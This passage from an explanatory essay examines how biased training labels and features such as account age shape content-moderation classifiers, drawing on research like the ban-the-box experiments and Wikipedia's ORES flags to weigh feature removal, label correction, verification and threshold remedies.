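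Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let Y be the truth, Y′ the biased label, Z the feature that developers might remove and X all the other features. The full model's score, Ŷ, is the average value of Y′ for people with the same X and Z. Removing Z gives scores that are at least as close to the truth, measured by average squared error, if

Cov(Ŷ, Y | X) ≤ 0

The condition requires that, among people who are alike in every other respect, those with higher scores are no more likely to break the rule. It holds in the forum example because account age raises the score but is unrelated to whether someone actually breaks the rule.

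The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so removal can also help when newcomers really are somewhat riskier. For a feature with two values, such as new or old, the algebra in the proof shows that keeping the feature increases the squared error if the gap in the labels is more than twice the true gap. Suppose that 10% of newcomers' posts and 5% of otherwise similar posts by old members break the rule. The classifier is more accurate with account age if biased labels widen this gap from 5 percentage points to 8, but more accurate without it if they widen the gap to 12.

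On Wikidata, knowing that an editor is anonymous seems to make the scores more accurate, even though reviewers were far more likely to undo harmless edits when the editor was anonymous. The blind review implied that the vandalism rates of anonymous and registered editors differed by more than 30 percentage points, but the rates in the rollback labels differed by only about 17. This comparison ignores the content of the edits.

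The labels alone can't show whether a feature meets the condition, because they don't contain the truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained two models to predict future arrests. One used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows who went on to offend, they simulated offending under different assumptions. The model without the policing feature was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than otherwise similar people, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to.

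Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested a case where they had a better measure of the true outcome. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, but cost is a biased measure of need because Black patients often get less treatment than equally sick white patients. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model left out past spending and demographic features such as race, age and sex. For every programme size they tried, it found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 features together, the result does not show what removing race alone would do.

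Errors in the labels are a reason to use fewer features when the errors depend on who wrote the post. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that if the errors are random noise, unrelated to any feature, more information generally helps. If a forum's moderators make careless mistakes about everyone, those mistakes are therefore no reason to remove account age.

### When removal makes it less accurate

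If what a classifier infers from account age is accurate, removing that feature discards useful information. Other features can replace some of it, but using them will also affect people who only resemble newcomers.

Suppose that advertisements make up 10% of posts from new accounts and 1% of posts from old ones, and that the forum gets equal numbers of posts from each group. Suppose also that 90% of posts from new accounts and 10% of posts from old ones open with a greeting. Among accounts of the same age, posts with and without a greeting are equally likely to be advertisements. But if account age is removed from the classifier's inputs, the classifier will learn that 9.1% of posts with a greeting are advertisements, compared with 1.9% of posts without one.

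| Writer | Likelihood ratio needed for removal, with account age | Without account age |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer who greets | 36 | 40 |
| Newcomer who doesn't | 36 | 207 |
| Old member who greets | 396 | 40 |
| Old member who doesn't | 396 | 207 |

Most newcomers gain almost nothing from the change. The forum now removes polite old members' posts on about a tenth of the evidence it used to require. Newcomers who skip the greeting benefit most, including advertisers, who can easily learn to skip it.

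### What happened when employers lost information

The best evidence on withholding information comes from "ban the box" laws in the US. These laws remove the question about criminal convictions from job applications and make employers wait until later in hiring to ask it. They are meant to help people with records, and supporters also hoped they would help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

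In 2015, New Jersey and New York City each began barring employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in both places, mostly chains such as restaurants and shops, before and after each law took effect. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly assigned felony convictions to some applicants. They used employers that had never asked about convictions as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period.

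When employers asked applicants about convictions, those without one got 63% more callbacks than those with one, and white applicants got 7% more than similar Black applicants. After these employers had to remove the question, the racial gap grew to 43%. In the 2016 version of the study, Black applicants without a conviction lost callbacks and white applicants with one gained them. Employers had apparently started to use race to guess who had a conviction.

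Agan and Starr think employers overestimated the difference in conviction rates between Black and white applicants, which would make this inaccurate statistical discrimination. A rough calculation supports them. Before the change, employers called back about 13.4% of applicants without a conviction and 8.2% of those with one. By one estimate that Agan and Starr cite, 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had weighted the two callback rates by those shares, white applicants would have received about 8% more callbacks than Black applicants. Even added to the original gap of 7%, that is far short of the 43% gap after the change. However, the young men applying for these jobs may have different conviction rates from the population as a whole.

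The experiment measured callbacks, while Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment by comparing places that adopted the laws at different times. They found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. According to Doleac, the decline lasted several years, and earlier trends did not explain it.

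That result has become less certain. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded some of the laws. After the corrections, one of the two government surveys still gave similar estimates, but the other no longer showed a clear effect on employment, and the difference between the surveys was statistically significant. An earlier study by Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger had found that Black men's employment rose after such laws. The evidence that employers relied more on race when choosing whom to call back is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fewer Black men were employed.

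The laws hid a fact about the individual and left the group visible. A forum would do the same if it removed members' past posts from the filter's data but kept their location. In the earlier example of members from two countries who had each written five harmless posts, the difference between them would rise from less than one percentage point back to 15. Unlike the employers, a filter retrained on accurate labels would not exaggerate the difference, but honest members from the first country would still lose the benefit of their good behaviour.

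Agan and Starr also describe a retail chain that gained information about applicants by introducing a personality test. Black applicants scored lower on average, but the test did not reduce the number of Black people the chain hired. David Autor and David Scarborough, who studied the chain, concluded that managers had been making assumptions based on race before they had the test.

### Why removing one feature changes the others

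When developers remove a feature, the trained model can put more weight on other features that predict the labels. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) gives the example of clerks who set interest rates by salary but add a penalty for some racial groups. A model trained with race as a feature learns the clerks' rule exactly and gives postcode no weight. If developers remove race, the model gives postcode a weight that grows with its correlation with race. White people in the affected areas then pay more too, even though the clerks never considered postcode.

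Removing obvious proxies along with the identity features can increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two features together revealed a person's group. Removing one of them and retraining the model raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Governments have faced this problem when predicting which unemployed people will use up their benefits. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* forbids the state to use characteristics such as age, race and gender in its model, but allows education, time in the last job and the local unemployment rate. The permitted variables may be partial proxies for the forbidden ones, but if the state banned them too, it would lose whatever information they provide about a person's chances of finding work.

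#### Averaging the group out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a three-step method for keeping the useful part of such features and illustrated it with data from this kind of programme.

1. Train the model with every feature, including the forbidden one, so that no other feature has to stand in for it.
2. Keep the weights that the model has learned for the other features.
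3. When scoring people, give everyone the same value for the forbidden feature, namely its average.

Suppose that on the forum, a new account adds 9 percentage points to the chance that a post is an advertisement, and a greeting adds 2 points whether the account is new or old. A simple additive model trained on accurate labels would produce the following results.

| Method | Extra score for a new account | Extra score for a greeting | Average gap between new and old accounts |
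|---|---|---|---|
| Use both features | 9 | 2 | 10.6 |
| Remove account age | 0 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average account age out | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |

If developers simply remove account age, the greeting's weight rises by 7.2 points. Newcomers write 90% of posts with a greeting and 10% of posts without one, so the greeting picks up 80% of the 9-point effect of a new account. Pope and Sydnor's method keeps the greeting's weight at 2 points, which is its value as evidence apart from account age. The remaining 1.6-point gap between newcomers and other users exists only because newcomers write more greetings.

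If the model is not additive, the forum can score each post twice, as if the account were new and as if it were old, and average the results. The post with a recommendation and a link would score 69% as new and 17% as old, so its final score would be 43% whoever wrote it. This is fair in the sense that identical posts get identical scores, but it loses some accuracy. Most posts with that evidence come from newcomers, so about 54% of them are advertisements. The averaged score is lower because the method does not use the link as a clue to the account's age.

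#### Where averaging fails

The method removes the whole effect of account age, whatever its cause. If newcomers really post more advertisements, the forum loses that information. If the effect comes from biased labels, the method may or may not remove the bias.

Training a model with the group as an input and then averaging out its effect works when the bias is a fixed penalty. Grabowicz and colleagues proved that this recovers the fair judgement if the labels equal that judgement plus an amount that depends only on the group, apart from random noise. The scores may all be too high or too low by the same amount, but the differences between people are right. The proof assumes enough data and a model flexible enough to learn the rule the clerks or moderators used.

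Moderators' bias may also depend on a post's content. Suppose they wrongly remove half of newcomers' honest posts that contain a link, but no other honest posts. A classifier trained on their decisions will score a plainly honest post with a link at 50% if it comes from a newcomer and at zero if it comes from an old member. Averaging the two scores gives every such post 25%, which turns the penalty on newcomers into a penalty on links. If 40% of newcomers' honest posts contain links and 10% of old members' do, the penalty still falls mostly on newcomers, averaging 10 percentage points for honest newcomers and 2.5 for honest old members.

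Averaging can also remove a correction that helps the group. In the college example, an algorithm with access to race would raise its predictions for Black students to make up for their teachers' biased letters. If the college then averaged race out, every student would get the same adjustment, and the biased letters would again lower Black students' predictions. A forum's record of past removals could cause the same problem. If moderators were harsher on newcomers, a filter that has averaged out account age can't correct for it.

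Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting the biased input first. The forum would estimate how much account age affected each member's record, remove that effect, and use the corrected record in the main model. It would have to decide beforehand how much of the difference in records was unfair, and it couldn't tell this from the records alone, because newcomers may really have broken the rules more often.

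All of this requires the forum to know who belongs to the group. It knows each account's age, but rarely which members speak a particular dialect. It could ask them or guess from their writing. If it guessed wrong about some members, the model would still put part of the dialect's penalty on the words its speakers use.

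## Do better content evidence and cleaner labels shrink the penalty?

A site can also keep account age as a feature but try to reduce its influence. In Phelps's model, employers rely on group membership because their tests are noisy, so a better test should shrink the penalty. This is broadly true when a filter's assumptions about each group are accurate. If those assumptions are false, better content evidence can increase the penalty before reducing it, and if the labels are biased, it may not help at all.

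On the forum where advertisements make up 10% of posts from new accounts and 1% of posts from old ones, a filter that ignores content gives honest posts those same probabilities of being advertisements, a gap of 9 percentage points. If the filter also detects whether a post both recommends a product and links to a shop, the averages for honest posts fall to 7.6% and 0.9%, and the gap shrinks to 6.7 points. But the gap grows to 52 points for the 2% of honest posts that do both, so the better filter helps most honest newcomers while penalising a few much more heavily.

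### When better information widens a gap

*Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of better information on a group's average pay. Better information helps firms match workers to jobs, which never lowers average pay. It also makes firms' prior beliefs about the group matter less, which usually raises pay for a group they underrate and lowers it for a group they overrate.

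In the paper's main example, a highly skilled worker produces 1 in a demanding job and 0.75 in an easier one, while a less skilled worker produces 0 in the demanding job and 0.25 in the easier one. Suppose 75% of a group is highly skilled but firms think only 25% is. Without a test, firms put everyone in the easier job and pay each worker 0.375. A perfect test raises average pay to 0.8125. Correcting the false belief accounts for 0.25 of the increase, and moving the highly skilled workers to the demanding job accounts for the other 0.1875.

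If firms overrate the group by the same amount, a perfect test lowers the group's average pay from 0.75 to 0.4375. Correcting the belief reduces pay by 0.5, and better matching raises it by only 0.1875.

Better information narrows the gap between equally skilled groups in the simpler model that Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg used for their mathematics forum experiment. Escudé and colleagues proved that it also does so more generally if the information is nearly perfect. For smaller improvements, their proof requires that firms overrate one group, underrate the other, and don't change anyone's job because of the new information. Higher skill must also make workers more productive in every job, and better signals must point to higher skill. If any of these conditions fails, the gap can widen.

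In another of their examples, half of each group is highly skilled, but firms think the share is 75% in one group and 25% in the other. A demanding job yields 4 with a highly skilled worker and loses 4 with anyone else. A basic job yields 1 or nothing. The average pay is as follows.

| Accuracy of the test | Overrated group | Underrated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
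| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 1.91 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

At 70% accuracy, firms give the demanding job only to members of the overrated group who pass the test. A more accurate test makes firms more confident in those workers, and extra confidence raises pay eight times as much in the demanding job as in the basic one. Nobody in the underrated group gets the demanding job until accuracy exceeds 80%.

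Something similar can happen on a forum. Suppose that 1% of posts from both new and old accounts are advertisements, but the filter assumes 10% for new accounts. The filter looks for a warning sign that appears in 40% of advertisements, and its developers gradually refine the sign so that it appears in fewer honest posts. The forum removes posts that score above 0.8.

| Honest posts with the warning sign | Likelihood ratio | Honest posts removed per 10,000 posts, new accounts | Honest posts removed per 10,000 posts, old accounts |
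|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.04% | 1,000 | 4 | 4 |

The weakest version of the filter removes nothing. The middle version is strong enough to push newcomers' posts over the removal threshold but too weak to overcome the false assumption about newcomers. A forum that upgrades its filter should therefore remeasure wrongful removals in each group, even if the new filter is more accurate overall.

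### Risk flags on Wikipedia

Human moderators also weigh evidence about the content against what they know about the writer. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how extra evidence changed moderators' decisions on Wikipedia, using RCFilters, a tool that flags recent edits with high ORES scores. Yellow flags mark edits that may be damaging, orange flags those that are likely damaging, and red flags those that are very likely damaging. The same list shows whether the editor is registered and has a profile page.

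Edits that score just above or just below a threshold are about equally risky, but only those above it get a flag. If reverts jump at the threshold, the flag is probably the cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The researchers applied it to edits on 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020 with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. They excluded edits by bots and counted reverts by other users within 48 hours.

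| Flag and type of editor | Reverted, just below the threshold | Reverted, just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The yellow flag cut the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9, and the orange flag cut it from 18 points to 5.7. Without flags, patrollers gave registered editors a lot of leeway. A registered editor's edit with a yellow flag was about as likely to be reverted as an unregistered editor's edit without one.

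The gap narrowed because patrollers became much stricter with registered editors. They also became stricter with unregistered editors, so an unregistered editor gained nothing directly from a flag. The extra strictness may still have been an improvement, because Wikidata's reviewers had missed a lot of vandalism by registered editors.

At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors. That result is less reliable evidence about patrollers because bots on some Wikipedias reverted edits above the same threshold.

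The result for profile pages was the opposite, with a yellow flag widening the gap. The flag raised reverts from 5.6% to 18.1% among registered editors without a profile page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% among those with one. The researchers found no clear difference at the other two thresholds. They suggest that patrollers may not have been very suspicious of editors without profile pages to begin with, so there was little unfairness for the flags to correct, and the flags may have added some.

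ORES was itself biased. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared its predictions with volunteers' judgements of the same edits and found that it overstated the risk from editors without profile pages, and overstated it much more for unregistered editors.

This is one reason equal revert rates would not prove that patrollers treated the groups fairly. Suppose 100 unregistered and 100 registered edits all have the same ORES score, but 40 of the unregistered edits and 50 of the registered ones are damaging. If patrollers revert 50 edits from each group, including all the damaging ones, they will undo 10 good edits by unregistered editors and none by registered editors.

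The researchers therefore also counted disputed reverts, in which a third editor undoes the revert. Among reverts of unregistered editors' edits, the disputed share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold or for editors without profile pages, and could not tell whether the effect differed between overscrutinised editors and others.

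Fewer disputes may mean fewer mistakes, but they may also mean that people didn't notice wrongful reverts or that a flag discouraged them from defending good edits.

The flags also penalized some edits arbitrarily. On English Wikipedia, a yellow flag raised the chance of a revert from about 6% to 17% for edits that were hardly riskier than those just below the threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest sorting edits by risk instead, as Huggle does, so that a tiny difference in score leads to only a small difference in attention.

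### Labels that hide the writer

Better content evidence can't correct biased labels, because a better language model trained on the same decisions may only learn the bias more precisely. Blind labelling addresses the bias more directly. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes Wiki Labels, a tool that shows volunteers an edit but not who made it. The volunteers judge whether the edit is damaging and, separately, whether the editor seems to have meant well. The second judgment matters for newcomers, who often break rules by mistake and may need help more than a warning.

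Blind labels did not remove the penalty. When Halfaker and Geiger had ORES score the same edit twice, the predicted chance of damage was 6.1% with the editor listed as registered and 8.8% with the editor listed as unregistered, an increase in the odds of about 1.5 times. The difference could be accurate, because blind labels preserve any real difference between the groups.

However, only part of the training data was labeled blind. According to TeBlunthuis and colleagues, it also included edits by established editors that the developers assumed were harmless, much as on Wikidata. This may explain some of the model's bias against other editors.

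A forum has to keep enough context for reviewers to understand a post. *Venire* (2024), a paper on a panel review system for comments, replaced usernames with pseudonyms when it asked people whether comments broke a rule against rudeness. Consistent pseudonyms let reviewers follow who is replying to whom without learning anyone's reputation.

Reviewers may also need to work without seeing each other's verdicts, because they may be more likely to find something wrong with a post if they can see that a moderator removed it. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) proposes randomly hiding earlier verdicts from some reviewers and comparing the quality of their work with that of the others.

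Where an experiment is impossible, the paper suggests comparing a team that started hiding the verdicts with one that did not. If errors fall from 12% to 7% in the first team and from 12% to 10% in the second, hiding the verdicts accounts for three of the first team's five points of improvement. This assumes that both teams would have improved equally without the change. The paper describes the method but reports no results from real moderation.

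Hiding the writer's identity does not reduce bias against a way of writing, as Halfaker and Geiger acknowledge. Labels also depend on who the reviewers are. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) collected toxicity ratings and moderation decisions from the same people and used them to simulate moderator pools with different demographic mixes. It concludes that when some groups are underrepresented among moderators, people get unequal protection from comments they consider toxic. Adding more reviewers from the same background will reduce careless mistakes but not the mistakes they share.

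### Reviewing posts that nobody flagged

Blind reviewers also need to see posts that nobody reported or flagged, or they will miss violations by people nobody suspected.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions researchers need to get exact estimates from such selected cases. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to check must be unrelated to the true answer, and people must check at least some cases of every kind. Random review meets both conditions by design, but ordinary moderation is unlikely to meet either.

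Violations are hard to find because they are rare. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7% of random Bluesky posts are unsafe. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 3,700 posts to find 100 unsafe ones.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, draws a daily sample that is more likely to include items with many views or high risk scores, though every item has some chance of selection (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). To correct for this uneven sampling, it weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

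Suppose a forum has 1,000 suspicious posts and 99,000 ordinary ones, and reviewers check 500 of each. They find 250 violations among the suspicious posts and 5 among the ordinary ones. Each suspicious post in the sample represents 2 posts and each ordinary one represents 198, so the estimated totals are 500 violations among suspicious posts and 990 among ordinary ones. The second estimate is based on only 5 violations, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 2,300.

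Pinterest found that the measured share of violations correlated only weakly with the number of user reports that moderators confirmed, which supports looking beyond user reports. But its main measure counts views, because the company wants to know what people see. A forum that wants to know how it treats writers should instead count each post once.

Pinterest uses a large language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly marks just 0.1% of the harmless content, about half of the violations it finds will be false. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep checking the model against human judgements.

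To compare groups, a forum would have to run those checks separately for each. Suppose 0.1% of posts break the rule in both groups, and the model catches 90% of those. If it wrongly marks 0.1% of old members' harmless posts and 0.3% of newcomers', the measured violation rates will be 0.19% and 0.39%. Newcomers will appear to break the rule twice as often, even though the posts were sampled at random.

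### Correcting labels by calculation

Human review is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to correct biased labels without it. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, change how much each example counts during training. In its simplest form, their method works like this:

1. Train a classifier on the existing labels.
2. Compare how often it predicts a violation in each group.
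3. If one group's rate is too high, give less weight to that group's violation labels and more to its clean ones.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat until the rates match.

One test of the method used images of handwritten digits, with the labels of a random 20% of the training images changed to "2". A classifier trained on these labels recognised 88.2% of new digits. The correction raised that to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% for a classifier trained on the true labels.

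This worked partly because the researchers knew that 10% of the images were really 2s and could set that rate as the method's target. A forum's operators don't know how often newcomers break the rules. If they set the method to assume that both groups post advertisements equally often when the true rates are 10% and 1%, it will remove a real difference as if it were bias.

Jiang and Nachum also assume that the labelers were otherwise trying to be accurate. In their model, bias therefore multiplies the odds of a violation label by the same amount for every post in a group. A false belief about the group's base rate can have that effect, but deleting innocent posts regardless of content does not. In the earlier example of such deletions, dividing newcomers' odds by 12 would correct the scores of their plainly innocent posts. But it would also lower the score of a newcomer's doubtful post from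 60% to 11%, while an old member's equally doubtful post would still score 51%.

The choice of fairness rule also matters. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that when some labels are biased, a classifier can recover the best possible decisions under a rule called equal opportunity but not under a stricter one called equalised odds. Suppose moderators catch every advertisement but mislabel a random fifth of newcomers' honest posts as advertisements. Every post labelled "honest" is then honest, so a forum can safely apply equal opportunity, which requires its filter to approve the same share of those posts in each group.

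Equalised odds would also require the filter to remove the same share of posts labelled as advertisements from each group. But some of the newcomers' honest posts are mislabelled as advertisements, and a good filter should approve them, so this requirement would rule out the best filter.

Another approach is to find and delete suspect labels. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) train a separate classifier for each group and look for examples where the label and the prediction clearly disagree. For instance, the method discards a violation label if the post's score is no higher than the average for posts in that group labeled clean.

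One study tested a method for finding wrong labels, using hate speech aimed at young adults and at older people. It compared ordinary labels with more careful ratings based on eight questions. The method found more of the wrong labels than a standard method that used one classifier for everyone, with similar precision. The groups were the targets of the posts rather than the writers, so the test doesn't show how well the method would correct bias against newcomers.

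The method assumes that label errors depend only on the group and the true answer, so consistent bias is the hardest for it to find. If moderators delete a fifth of newcomers' honest posts at random, the deleted posts will look much like the ones they left up, and the method can find many of them. But if moderators delete nearly every newcomer's post with a link, a classifier trained only on newcomers' posts will learn that links mean advertisements. Its predictions will agree with the labels, so the method won't detect the errors.

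Newer work has not removed the need for outside information. Fair-OBNC, a recent method described in *GFLC* (2025), changes labels to bring the groups' rates closer together, so it also risks erasing a real difference. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that existing methods for reducing label bias work only if true labels are available or the bias is already known.

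A small blind review can supply that knowledge by estimating f and m, the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations in the earlier label-bias formula. Reversing the formula turns a group's scores into estimates of the true chance of a violation:

(score − f) / (1 − m − f)

Dobi and colleagues use the same calculation to correct for their language model's mistakes. If f is 20% for newcomers and 2% for old members, and no violations are missed, a newcomer's score of 60% and an old member's score of 51% both become 50%. Reviewing 400 innocent newcomers' posts would measure f to within about four percentage points, which is far less work than relabelling all the training data. But the calculation is correct for each post only if the error rates are the same for every kind of post in the group.

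### Letting users verify themselves

Users can also provide the missing evidence themselves. For example, adults can verify their age in ChatGPT, after which OpenAI stops predicting it.

Adults whom the model misjudged must give a photograph of their face or identity document to an outside company, Persona. OpenAI says that it never receives the images and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Someone without a camera can use a document instead, but it must be valid, show a clear photograph and be of a type that Persona accepts in that country. Verification is unavailable for some accounts.

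People who can't verify their identity may end up worse off than if verification weren't offered. Suppose new accounts on the photography forum write 100 advertisements and 900 honest posts. If the writers of 800 honest posts verify their identity and no advertisers do, half of the remaining posts are advertisements. An unverified newcomer's post with a recommendation and a link then has a 95% chance of being an advertisement, up from 69%, so the forum will remove it. The inference is accurate, but acting on it penalises honest people for lacking a document or wanting to stay anonymous.

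The example also assumes that advertisers won't verify their identity, though shop owners have passports and could do so. An identity document shows whether someone is an adult, but not whether a photographer is recommending a tripod honestly. If advertisers verified as readily as everyone else, verification wouldn't help the forum tell whether a first post was an advertisement. It would help mainly by making it harder for advertisers to return under a new name after a ban.

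Even a lighter requirement, such as having an account, can drive people away. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite research by Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw on wikis that began requiring an account to edit. Reverted edits fell, but so did good contributions.

A forum could instead ask for evidence about the post, such as a photograph of the broken tripod. That would take an honest newcomer a minute and require no identity document, though a determined advertiser could fake the picture.

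## Do competition, penalties, thresholds and quotas carry over?

Competition, penalties, thresholds and quotas carry over in part. Competition and penalties are remedies for prejudice, but a site may not be under competitive pressure, and penalties can also punish accurate inference. Separate thresholds let a site favour a group openly once its scores are accurate. Quotas are meant to break the self-confirming beliefs in Arrow's model, but a site that controls its own filter can often break them more directly.

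### Competition

In Becker's theory, prejudice lowers employers' profits, which gives them a reason to discriminate less. Essential Scholars (2023) applies the law of demand to argue that employers will discriminate less as discrimination costs them more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) describes employers who hire too few women and pay more for equally skilled men. In a perfectly competitive market, rivals with lower costs eventually drive them out of business.

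Arrow's objection to the taste theory rests on this prediction. Competition can also put firms with false beliefs at a disadvantage, as Aigner and Cain argued. But it rewards accurate inference, so it won't remove a penalty on newcomers if newcomers do in fact post more advertisements. It may not break Arrow's loop either, because in Coate and Loury's model every employer draws workers from the same pool and sees the same evidence, so no rival is better informed.

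Becker expected prejudice to survive where firms face little competition, and observed that monopolies discriminated against Black people more often. Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel argued in 1962 that when regulators cap a monopoly's profits, its managers lose little by indulging their tastes, because they couldn't have kept the extra money.

Volunteer moderators are in a similar position, since they don't share in a site's revenue and lose nothing by removing an honest newcomer's post. The site's owner does lose something, which may be why Reddit wants its communities to rely less on account-age rules.

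Even the company may not notice how many posts it loses when its filter drives newcomers away. Suppose the filter wrongly removes the first posts of 100 honest newcomers, and 10 of them leave. If each of those 10 would have written 50 more posts, the site loses 500 future posts but records only the 100 removals. By contrast, an advertisement that the filter misses brings complaints the same day.

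For competition to work, people who are rejected also need somewhere else to go. In Becker's model, as Onuchic explains, the market becomes almost completely segregated, and the least prejudiced firms hire only Black workers. Newcomers rejected by a photography forum could join a friendlier one, but the experienced photographers whose advice they wanted would still be on the old one. Someone who wants to correct a Wikipedia article can't do it on a rival encyclopedia.

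### Penalties

A regulator or a site's owner could impose the penalty that competition does not. In the earlier example, moderators whose dislike of newcomers was worth 0.3 used a removal threshold of 0.5 for newcomers' posts instead of 0.8. Penalizing them 0.3 for every newcomer's post they remove would exactly offset that dislike.

The same charge would stop a forum with no such taste from removing any newcomer's post, because its threshold for newcomers would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 and no probability exceeds 1.

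Charging only for wrongful removals does less damage. If moderators pay k for each honest newcomer's post they remove, their threshold becomes

(c − t + k) / (1 + k)

Here c is the threshold without any taste or penalty, and t is the value of the taste. A charge of 1.5 brings the prejudiced moderators back to 0.8.

| Penalty | Threshold for newcomers, taste of 0.3 | Threshold for newcomers, no taste |
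|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 for every removal | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 for every wrongful removal | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The unprejudiced forum still becomes too lenient. If 10% of newcomers' posts are advertisements, it now removes a post only if the likelihood ratio is at least about 104, instead of 36. It leaves up posts with ratios between 36 and 104, although at least 80% of them are advertisements.

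A charge for wrongful removals would also help moderators discover their mistakes. Moderators with the false belief described earlier think that 20 of every 100 newcomers' posts at the edge of removal are honest, when the true number is 73. They would notice the error because they would be charged more than they expected. A charge for every removal wouldn't help them notice, because it would be the same whether they were right or wrong.

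Developers can add a penalty to training by making mistakes about newcomers count for more. But mistakes in training are measured against the labels, so if the labels are biased, developers have to base the penalty on a separate check, such as blind relabelling.

A regulator could also try to find and forbid prejudice. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator who can't tell which firms are prejudiced or which facts about applicants predict performance. If the regulator bans the use of group membership, prejudiced firms will use any other fact that reveals the group, even one they consider useless for predicting performance. Banning more facts limits this but makes unprejudiced firms' predictions worse.

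In their model, the dilemma disappears if firms use algorithms and must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then let firms use every predictive fact but require those with the same prediction function to make the same decisions. This result assumes that group membership reveals nothing about performance once the other facts are known. But account age gives a forum extra information, so an auditor would still have to decide how large its effect should be. Disclosure would at least show whether a forum used a threshold of 0.5 for newcomers and 0.8 for everyone else.

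### Separate thresholds

Rambachan and colleagues also consider a planner who controls the algorithm and wants to favour a disadvantaged group. They conclude that this preference should have no effect on training. The planner should proceed in three steps:

1. Train the most accurate predictor possible, using every informative feature, including the group.
2. If the labels differ from the truth, correct the predictions using beliefs about how they differ.
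3. Set a separate threshold for each group, according to how much weight its outcomes deserve.

Lowering the hiring threshold for a group lets an employer hire more of its members while still choosing the strongest applicants among them. Restricting the predictor would discard information about which members are the best candidates.

The argument carries over to moderation if the scores are accurate. A forum that wants to protect honest newcomers can raise the removal threshold for newcomers from 0.8 to 0.9, knowing that it will leave up between four and nine advertisements for each honest post it saves.

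Thresholds can also correct a simple form of label bias. In the earlier example where moderators wrongly remove 20% of newcomers' innocent posts and 2% of old members', a post with an 80% chance of breaking the rule scores 0.84 if it comes from a newcomer and 0.804 if it comes from an old member. Setting the threshold at 0.84 for newcomers and 0.804 for old members holds both groups to the same standard.

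This fails when the bias depends on the content. Suppose newcomers write 100 posts with a link, of which 50 are advertisements, and 100 posts that repeat a shop's slogan, of which 85 are advertisements. The moderators delete every advertisement. They also delete 80% of the honest link posts but none of the honest slogan posts. A classifier trained on their decisions scores the link posts at 0.90 and the slogan posts at 0.85, even though the slogan posts are more likely to be advertisements.

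| Decision about newcomers' posts | Advertisements removed | Honest posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.80 (both kinds) | 135 | 65 |
| Remove above 0.87 (links only) | 50 | 50 |
| Remove above 0.95 (neither) | 0 | 0 |
| Remove slogans only | 85 | 15 |

The forum considers removing an honest post four times as bad as leaving an advertisement up, so it should remove only the slogan posts. No threshold for newcomers removes only those posts, and the best one available removes nothing.

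Rambachan and colleagues' theorem still holds in this example because of its second step. A planner who knew that moderators deleted 80% of honest link posts could correct the link posts' score to 0.50 before setting any threshold. But the planner would need to know this rate for each kind of post, and the training data don't include it. In the hiring example, where performance reviews may be biased, the paper suggests only a different threshold for the disadvantaged group. That is enough only if the reviews still rank the group's members correctly.

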